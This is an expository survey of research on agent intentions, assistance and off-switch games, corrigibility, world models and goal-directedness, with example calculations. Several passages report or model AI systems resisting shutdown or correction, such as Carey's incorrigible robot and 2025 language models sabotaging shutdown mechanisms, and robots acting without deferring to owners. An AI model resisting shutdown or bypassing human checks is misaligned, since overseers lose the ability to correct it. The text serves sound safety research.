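All these systems store intentions explicitly. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning usually does not, so *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by the reasons for an action. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some alternative action would have been at least as good for it, had that alternative been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. This definition concerns why the agent acts now, whereas Bratman's theory concerns its commitment to a future plan.

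As expected, the definition implies that a dental patient intends the filling but not the pain. Suppose the filling is worth 10 to her and the pain is worth −3, so going to the dentist is worth 7 and staying at home is worth 0. If staying at home were guaranteed to produce the filling, it would be worth 10 and she would stay at home, so she intends the filling. If staying at home were guaranteed to produce the pain, it would be worth −3 and she would still go, so she does not intend the pain.

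Sometimes no single outcome is enough to make the alternative as good. Someone may give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to save tax, and would keep the money if only one of these applied. The full definition therefore uses a set of outcomes that together make the alternative as good, with no unnecessary members. All three of the donor's reasons count as intended, but receiving the charity's newsletter does not. The definition also covers means to an end, so a robot that has to avoid being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends to avoid being switched off.

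Researchers can apply the definition without knowing an agent's utilities by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with the definition if the agent chooses optimally after every such intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain.

Researchers applied the test to agents trained on the video game CoinRun. One agent had always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped going to the end once it had the coin, so it had intended to get the coin.

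The test is less reliable when researchers cannot hold one outcome fixed without changing something else. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, GPT-4 refused because the added sentence made the danger of the request more obvious.

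## Agents that are unsure what the goal is

The agents described so far could be wrong about the world, but not about their goal. Somebody turned the owner's instruction into utilities, a reward or a formula, and the courier robot pursued the result as if it were exactly what the owner wanted. But an owner who says "take this parcel to room 4" leaves a lot out, such as whether the parcel is urgent or is a surprise present for somebody in the room.

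A designer can instead have the robot treat the instruction as evidence of what the owner wants. The goal is then a hidden part of the state, like the tiger behind the door, and the robot learns about it from what the owner says and does.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation as a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. It consists of:

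- a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible goals, one of which, θ, is the human's actual goal;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and the goal, and which both players receive;
- a prior distribution over the first state and the goal, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ.

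Both players see the state and each other's actions, but only the human sees θ. The human is a player and can choose actions to teach the robot, whereas in an earlier, similar model by Alan Fern and colleagues, the human was part of the environment.

The robot tries to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them as its own. If it learns that the human wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get coffee for the human but does not want to drink any itself.

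After each human action, the robot updates its belief about θ by Bayes's rule, using the chance that a human with each goal would have acted that way. Suppose the courier's owner either wants the parcel delivered at once, even if that interrupts a meeting, or wants nobody disturbed. The courier starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. It expects an owner in a hurry to add the word "now" seven times in ten, and an owner who wants quiet to add it one time in ten. The owner says only "take this parcel to room 4". The probability of a hurry falls to

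(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.25.

Then the owner walks over and holds the lift for the courier. If an owner in a hurry does this six times in ten, and the other kind one time in ten, the probability rises to

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.67.

These results depend on the accuracy of the courier's model of its owner. If this owner holds the lift for everybody, the gesture gives the courier no information, and the probability should have stayed at 0.25. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that many plausible errors in a model of human behaviour can seriously distort the inferred goal.

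An assistant that is still unsure of the goal can choose the action with the best average result over the likely goals. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares this with picking one goal at random, weighted by probability, and pursuing it. When the fastest plan for the likeliest goal would put another goal out of reach, averaging kept both reachable. But in one problem where the assistant had inferred the wrong goal, averaging failed, while the random method sometimes helped.

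An assistance game is a decentralised POMDP that is easier to solve than most because the goal is the only private information. The imagined coordinator's problem has one hidden state for each pair of a state and a goal, and the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ. But the coordinator must still choose an action for the human under every possible goal, so with five actions and ten goals there are 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, possible prescriptions for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor without losing optimality by using the fact that the human knows everything the robot knows.

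### Why people should teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If making one of each instead leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth 50, the human gives up 0.02 and gains about 4.

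In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). At the lower limit the two choices tie, because 92 staples and 51 of each are both worth 51. A robot that assumes people ignore it will misread a human who teaches this way.

### The off-switch game

A robot that is unsure of the goal may have a reason to let a human stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot with three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, it can switch itself off, or it can defer by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

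Suppose the courier plans to throw out some old boxes to make room for the parcel. It thinks there is a 0.9 probability that this is worth 10 to the owner and a 0.1 probability that it is worth −20, because the boxes might contain something the owner wants. The owner knows what is in them.

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Throw the boxes out now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
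| Defer to an owner who always decides correctly | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |

The courier defers. The extra 2 is the value of the information in the owner's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who always decides correctly, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth

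0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*.

This is less than 7 when *e* is above 2/11, or about 18 per cent, so the courier then throws the boxes out without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think acting without asking is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not let the child switch it off.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In a common model, the human allows an action of utility U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, the owner allows the useful clear-out 88 per cent of the time and the harmful one 2 per cent, and deferring is worth 7.9. With β = 10, these figures are 73 and 12 per cent, and deferring is worth only 6.3, so the courier acts alone.

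A designer could make the courier defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but a robot that knows too little about its owner's wishes also proposes the wrong actions. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the robot has no reason to defer

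The courier's incentive to defer shrinks as it becomes more certain of what the owner wants. If the probability that the owner wants the boxes falls from 0.1 to 0.01, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. The courier now defers only if the owner errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. If the courier is certain that the boxes are rubbish, any chance that the owner will err makes it act alone.

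This is harmless if the certainty is justified, but an off switch is most useful when the robot is wrong. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines robots whose model of the reward contains errors. Suppose a programmer forgot that old boxes can hold anything of value. The courier then assigns that possibility zero probability, and conditioning on evidence can never raise it. When the owner reaches for the switch, the courier concludes that the owner is making a mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from Carey's work that a robot with a wrong prior can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent this.

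The robot may also have another way to learn what the owner wants. If the courier could disable its switch, read the owner's inventory and then decide, it would get the full 9 without depending on the owner's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list as a limitation that the human's decision is the only source of information in their model.

The basic game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files from a human's computer. Only the human knows which operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which type of code it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

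| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human can't tell which code it has. The human's best response is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff of running the code is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. Over all four cases this averages 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the human knows that a request means modern code. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, so the best policy is to act without asking half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational.

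The assistant can fix this by telling the human which code it has. The human can then refuse in both harmful cases, which raises the average payoff to 2, and the assistant can always ask. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to report everything it observes has an optimal policy of always deferring. Partial remedies, however, can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, this happened when the human was shown the full version number instead of its first digit, though the average payoff rose from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can have the same effect.

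In all these cases, the assistant bypasses the human because doing so gives the human a better result under the model. An owner who wants the switch to work even when the model is wrong cannot rely on the shared reward alone.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two robots that can each act or ask for supervision. When the robots were unsure whether their interests conflicted, in some cases a robot surprisingly became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational.

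### Owners who cannot rank the options

So far the owner has had a definite utility for every outcome. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) begins with such an owner, who sends the robot a list of choices before it acts. For example, the owner might prefer a risotto with 6.5 measures of butter to one with 3.5. The owner sometimes chooses at random between options of similar value. The robot uses the choices to form a probability distribution over utility functions. With this owner, the robot has a reason to defer only if it keeps track of its uncertainty. A standard neural network gives a single best estimate, which is not enough.

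Some owners cannot rank certain options. In their paper on incomplete preferences, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the robot, because she may choose differently the next time. Suppose the owner cannot compare the options in 40 per cent of the courier's questions and answers those at random. A courier that assumes the owner can rank every option would count about half of these answers as mistakes. It would then put the owner's error rate at 20 per cent or more, above the limit of 2/11, and stop deferring even on questions the owner can answer reliably. People who compare pairs of answers to train language models usually face such forced choices, because they cannot mark two answers as incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want the robot's model to allow for incomplete preferences.

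They also consider the instruction "shut down". If an agent's utility is the sum of one number for its task and another for whether it is on or off, its preference between on and off doesn't depend on what the human says. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result. Under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will prevent people from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will cause it to be pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the theorem but questions how much it supports fears of a catastrophe.

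Benavoli and colleagues propose that the agent's preference between "on" and "off" should depend on the instruction, and that obeying the instruction should have strict priority over the task. Lexicographic utilities can express this priority, under which no amount of useful work would justify evading a shutdown. They admit that such a preference is hard to learn from people's choices. Another drawback is that the agent would give up any amount of useful work to make disobedience slightly less likely.

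Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which this problem occurred in practice. Language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most of the models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence over the user's messages.

### One round of mutual reasoning

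A robot that is willing to follow its owner's wishes may still be unable to recognise them. Lazarski and Fisac give an example with building blocks in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026). A human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the human going first. The target is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 to the score and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

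A naive robot assumes that the human acts as if working alone. A human who wants the wide shape must then place a block at the side, while one who wants the tall shape is equally likely to start with either position. If the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is *b*, seeing a block at the side raises it to

*b* / (*b* + ½(1 − *b*)) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

When *b* is below 1/3, this is still below 1/2, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human starts on top, the robot is certain that the human wants the tall shape. A human who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it.

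Lazarski and Fisac's solution adds one round of reasoning. The robot imagines a human who knows how the naive robot would respond, and who also knows that it sometimes picks the worse action. With *b* = 0.2 and a moderate amount of such noise, that human would expect these rewards:

| Human's goal | First block at the side | First block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

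A human who wants the wide shape now starts at the side, and one who wants the tall shape starts on top. A robot that expects this learns the goal from a single block, whatever its initial belief.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that, for a fully rational human, this procedure gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game if two conditions hold. The reasoning must lead to different human actions for different goals, and choosing those actions must not reduce the team's reward. If one action is best for two goals, the theorem does not apply. When it does apply, the procedure takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal.

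The more sophisticated robot can do worse than the naive one if the human isn't reasoning this way. Suppose *b* = 0.2 is accurate and the human chooses at random when either position would suit the tall shape. The naive robot builds the wrong shape whenever the human wants the wide one, which is 20 per cent of the time. The more sophisticated robot takes every block at the side as a request for the wide shape, so it is wrong in half of the tall cases, or 40 per cent of the time. Lazarski and Fisac reply to such criticism that their robot gives people more control over the result. That is true for people who know or discover the convention, but Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only on this block example.

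### An assistance game in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had solved only small assistance games, typically with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes one with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in Minecraft, and only the human can see the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

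PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, failed to train an effective assistant. Early in training, the assistant placed most of its blocks incorrectly, so it learned to do almost nothing. With standard PPO, the assistant built 0 per cent of the house, and with the best modified version it built 7 per cent.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. The program then uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of actions, with the same search method that AlphaZero uses for chess and Go. In the same test, with a simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158.

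The simulated human matters a great deal, because the assistant learns to help whoever it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. Programs that maximised the reward built much faster than these people, and programs that only imitated them built too slowly. Programs that combined imitation with planning came closest to matching them.

They then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained in ways that resemble the usual training of language models. These results are with the combined human model:

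| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict a builder's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard later stage of training for language models, because the researchers could not easily apply it to this game.

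### Asking or acting

For an assistant that communicates in words, the main decision is often whether to ask a question. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat a conversation as an assistance game. Their system, REVOIR, works in three steps:

1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
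2. It simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and estimates how much better it could respond after each answer.
3. It asks a question only if the expected improvement is greater than the cost to the user of reading and answering it.

On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. When users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR asked less and relied on the corrections. More reasoning did not have this effect on ordinary models. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification, which made its answers worse.

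Language models played the users in these tests, so real people may respond differently. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss a question that helps only in combination with another, just as listening only once was not worthwhile in the tiger problem.

In an assistance game, an instruction is only evidence about a hidden goal. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gave instructions more authority. OpenAI wanted its models to obey a "chain of command", made up of the Model Spec and instructions from the company, developers and users, even when some people would object to the outcome. The company's own goal was to benefit humanity, but it did not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative.

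## What good performance implies about an agent's inner model

The designer of a robot in an assistance game programs it with beliefs about its owner's goal, but nobody programs beliefs into a neural network that learns by trial and error. If such a network does well on many different goals, must it still contain something like beliefs about its environment?

The theories described so far do not settle what good performance implies about an agent's inner model. A belief state is sufficient for acting optimally when the true state is hidden, but a quite different mechanism might work just as well. Savage's theorem derives beliefs from orderly preferences, not from success, and those beliefs may be false. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out that it may be possible to fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that picks every action at random.

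In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. But their notion of a model is so weak that a policy of always taking the same action can count as one. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different version in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They show that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that it updates in response to its senses. However, the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial.

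### Recovering a model from choices

Richens and colleagues derive an accurate model of the environment from competence alone. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.
- The agent has a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
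- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Suppose a lift comes within a minute of a call with probability 0.3, and a researcher wants to find out whether the courier robot's policy reflects this. The researcher tells the courier to turn left or right and then call the lift ten times. If the courier turns left, it meets the goal when the lift comes within a minute on at most r of the calls, and if it turns right, when the lift does so on more than r. The courier has to choose with its first move, before it has called the lift.

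| r | Chance of at most r prompt arrivals | Chance of more than r | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An optimal courier switches from right to left at r = 3, which it would do only if the lift's probability were between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 calls instead of ten, this range would narrow to between 0.296 and 0.306. The researcher can recover a full table of transition probabilities from the policy by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

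An imperfect courier may switch too early or too late. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07. The same bound holds for a courier that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on all goals up to depth 901. An agent therefore needs an accurate model to achieve even a low success rate on very long tasks.

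The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the lift breaks down on one ride in a thousand, the bound for δ = 0.1 and n = 101 is about 0.005. The courier could act as if breakdowns never happened, or were more than five times as common as they are.

An agent can succeed at one-step goals without knowing how likely each action is to work. If the courier only has to be upstairs at the next step, it needs to know only which action is most likely to get it there. It would choose the lift whether the lift and the stairs worked with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.3 and 0.1. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which controls the temperature without a model of the room by switching the heating on below a set point and off above it.

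Richens and colleagues tested the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve goals of greater depth n.

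The theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan or that any part of the network stores it as a table. Richens and colleagues also show that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model of the environment, the same procedure recovers that model, even if the model is false. For a courier that relied on an outdated model of the lift, the procedure would recover the outdated probabilities.

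Competence at every goal is a strong assumption. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic policies that use only the current state and the goal. They prove that, for any δ between 0 and 1, any such policy that is not optimal fails to meet the standard on some sufficiently deep goal. One reason is that small shortfalls multiply. If the courier completes each delivery with probability 0.98 when 0.99 is possible, its chance of completing 69 in a row is less than half the best possible chance. This limits the result of Richens and colleagues less than it might seem to, because their proof needs competence at only n goals for each transition.

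Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, so a courier might pass the test for the lift and fail it for the ramp. Part of their error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but another part depends on δ and remains however deep the goals are. Their algorithm also takes the true probability as an input, so a tester can use it to confirm that an agent has learned something the tester already knows, but not to learn anything new about the environment.

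### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, provided δ is less than 1/2. This limit is needed because an agent that chose its first move by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best possible chance of success on every either-or goal of this kind, yet its choices would reveal nothing.

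Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent cannot see the true state, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals have no deadline, so a blind courier that moves at random will eventually call the lift as many times as the goal requires. Only the first move matters, and choosing it well requires information about the lift's probability.

This works because the goals refer to true states, so the courier can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to observations, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

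Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, instead asks what an agent must be able to predict about its own observations. The agent has to do well only on average over a set of tests. In each test, it bets for or against a particular outcome of a sequence of actions before the actions are carried out. Its regret is the proportion by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance.

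Suppose the courier is outside room 4 and sees a shut door. In one history, it saw a group of people go in five minutes ago, and in another, it saw them leave. The test is whether anybody answers a knock. The probability that someone does is 0.9 after the first history and 0.1 after the second, so the best bets are "yes" and "no" respectively, and each wins with probability 0.9.

If the courier's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet "yes" with the same probability q in both. Its chances of winning are then

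people went in: 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q;

people left: 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q.

These average 0.5 for any q, whereas the courier could have had 0.9. Merging the two histories therefore gives an average regret of 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. No betting rule can reduce this, because the courier's memory no longer holds the information.

More generally, suppose two histories call for opposite bets, and the right bet wins with probability at least 1/2 + γ in each. An agent that merges them has an average regret of at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ). If the courier's average regret over many pairs of histories and tests is 0.02, it can merge histories as different as those in the example in at most 4.5 per cent of cases. It can merge histories more often when the bets are close to a coin toss, because a wrong bet then adds very little regret.

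The same argument applies to conditions that affect several tasks. In Nayebi's example, a nearby predator should change both where an animal looks for food and how it gets home. To do well at both tasks, the animal must keep track of the danger even after the predator disappears from view. Nayebi compares the functional role of such persistent variables to that of emotions, but the theorem shows only that the agent stores the information, not that it feels anything.

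### Predictions without the mechanism

Good bets show which outcome is more likely but not how likely it is. A courier should bet "yes" whether the probability of an answer is 0.6 or 0.9, so these bets alone do not show whether its policy reflects the difference.

A researcher can recover the number by letting the courier choose between betting on the answer and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The chance at which it switches to the lottery reveals its probability, much as the owner's choices between gambles revealed the utility of a late delivery. Nayebi proves that with K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of *d*, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most 2*d* + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05, and a regret of 0.01 raises this limit to 0.15.

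Even exact predictions may not reveal the hidden mechanism. If two mechanisms give the same probabilities of observations after every sequence of actions, an agent can predict those observations perfectly without distinguishing the mechanisms. It also doesn't have to remember a difference that no test of its predictions depends on.

Transition probabilities also don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a hidden switch is set at random to up or down before each call, and the courier can press button A or button B. In one building, both buttons work when the switch is up, and neither works when it is down. In another, only A works when the switch is up, and only B works when it is down. Each button works half the time in both buildings, so the transition probabilities are the same. But if the courier pressed A and the lift came, B would also have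 worked in the first building and would have failed in the second.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers a world model from a policy and known goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the goal from a policy and a world model. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how far an agent behaves as if it were pursuing a given goal.

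Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, builds on Dennett's intentional stance. To calculate it for a candidate utility function:

1. For each expected utility that a policy could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a range of predictions, from a clumsy pursuer of the goal to a perfect one.
2. Score each prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the agent's actual choices.
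3. Take the best score and subtract the score of a prediction that gives every action the same probability.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives this choice a probability of 0.8, so its average score, using natural logarithms, is

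0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Guessing at random scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that ignored the cheese would get 0. Doubling the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change these scores. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also get 0.69, because the measure captures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether it helps or harms the goal.

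If nobody knows an agent's utility function, researchers can search a set of candidates for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. *The Veto Variable* stresses that a high score shows only that some utility function fits the behaviour, not that the agent has that function. Agents with different utility functions can behave alike.

### Does the goal depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their technical examples is a grid with no cheese in it. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is also optimal. The measure gives 0 in this case, which seems right, and they accept that such technical problems are easy to address.

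Their objection about the level of detail is harder to answer. A mouse that always goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, want any food, or want to stop other mice from getting the cheese. All three goals predict the same choices in the experiment, so they get the same score. Replacing the cheese with bread would distinguish some of these goals, but the researcher has to think of the alternatives first, and a more detailed description of the goal is always possible.

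An agent's behaviour is also harder to interpret when other agents are present. If two mice compete for the cheese, one that moves away from it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues model a single agent. Modelling two agents that respond to each other requires assumptions about how each reasons about the other, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

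Looking inside the agent may not help either, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, since a goal that is hard to read from raw weights might still be detectable in the network's activity.

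*The Veto Variable* replies to this kind of worry that the measure makes the interpretation explicit. Two researchers who use the same causal model and candidate goals will calculate the same score for a policy. This answers the charge that the number is arbitrary, but the result still depends on the researchers' choices. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

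The recovered world models also depend on how researchers describe the states and goals, but once researchers have chosen a description, they can compare the models with the environment. They can check a goal they attribute to an agent only against its behaviour in new situations, which they can predict only to a limited extent. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well an agent's past behaviour predicts its actions in a new environment, even assuming that a world model guides the agent.

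Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) respond to these limits in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by examining an agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour. This lets them judge its actions against both the actual environment and what the agent represents as true. If a courier goes to the wrong room, for example, it may have the wrong goal or the wrong map, and it may not be possible to tell which from its route alone.

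## Testing language models for beliefs and preferences

A courier robot built on a language model can answer questions as well as act, so researchers can compare its answers with its decisions. They have to interpret the answers carefully, because the model was trained on many discussions of knowledge, belief and rational choice, and it may answer correctly only because its training text contained a similar question.

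### Puzzles about who knows what

The muddy children puzzle is so well known that a language model could solve it from memory. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (March 2026) altered it in *Beyond Memorization* to separate recall from reasoning. The model plays one of ten characters. Its prompt contains the public announcement, what the character sees, and everybody's answers in earlier rounds. It must say whether it is muddy, with "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". The researchers asked only about the first round in which the character can work out the answer, because in other rounds the model could copy the right answer from the history.

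The puzzles varied in their story and in who sees whom. Some used familiar characters, such as muddy children or wise men in coloured hats, and others used new ones, such as gymnasts waiting to hear who has reached an Olympic final. In the standard puzzle everybody sees everybody else, so a simple formula gives the answer. If the father announces that at least q children are muddy, and k of them are, the muddy ones find out in round k − q + 1 and the clean ones a round later. In the altered version each character sees only a random selection of the others. No such formula exists for this version, so the solver has to eliminate possible worlds round by round.

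The test covered nine models and 1,400 puzzles. Five of the models, including Claude Opus 4.6, got between 46 and 52 per cent of the standard muddy children puzzles right, about the same as guessing between "Yes" and "No". The prompt's instructions were to answer before explaining, which may have handicapped models that did not reason first. The table gives the other four models' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and here give equal weight to the "Yes" and "No" puzzles.

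| Model | Familiar story, full view | New story, full view | Familiar story, partial view | New story, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

When everybody could see everybody else, using a new story made almost no difference to the scores. Limiting who could see whom lowered every score sharply. Under those limits, three of the four models did better on the new stories, perhaps because a familiar story leads a model to give the familiar solution.

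In an earlier version of the study, the researchers read 100 samples of Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning for each type of puzzle. The model treated the task as a variant of a known puzzle in 62 per cent of the muddy children samples and 54 per cent of the gymnast samples, and its accuracy was about 97 per cent on both. On the puzzles with partial views, the share fell to 15 per cent. The model wrote about Kripke models and eliminating worlds instead, but its accuracy dropped to 67 per cent.

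Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models succeed by mapping a puzzle onto a familiar one, and struggle when they have to reason about knowledge. The length of the calculation may also matter. In the partial-view puzzles, at least eight of the ten characters have the property, so there are only 56 possible worlds. A short program can check these instantly, but checking them in words takes many steps. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced its answer.

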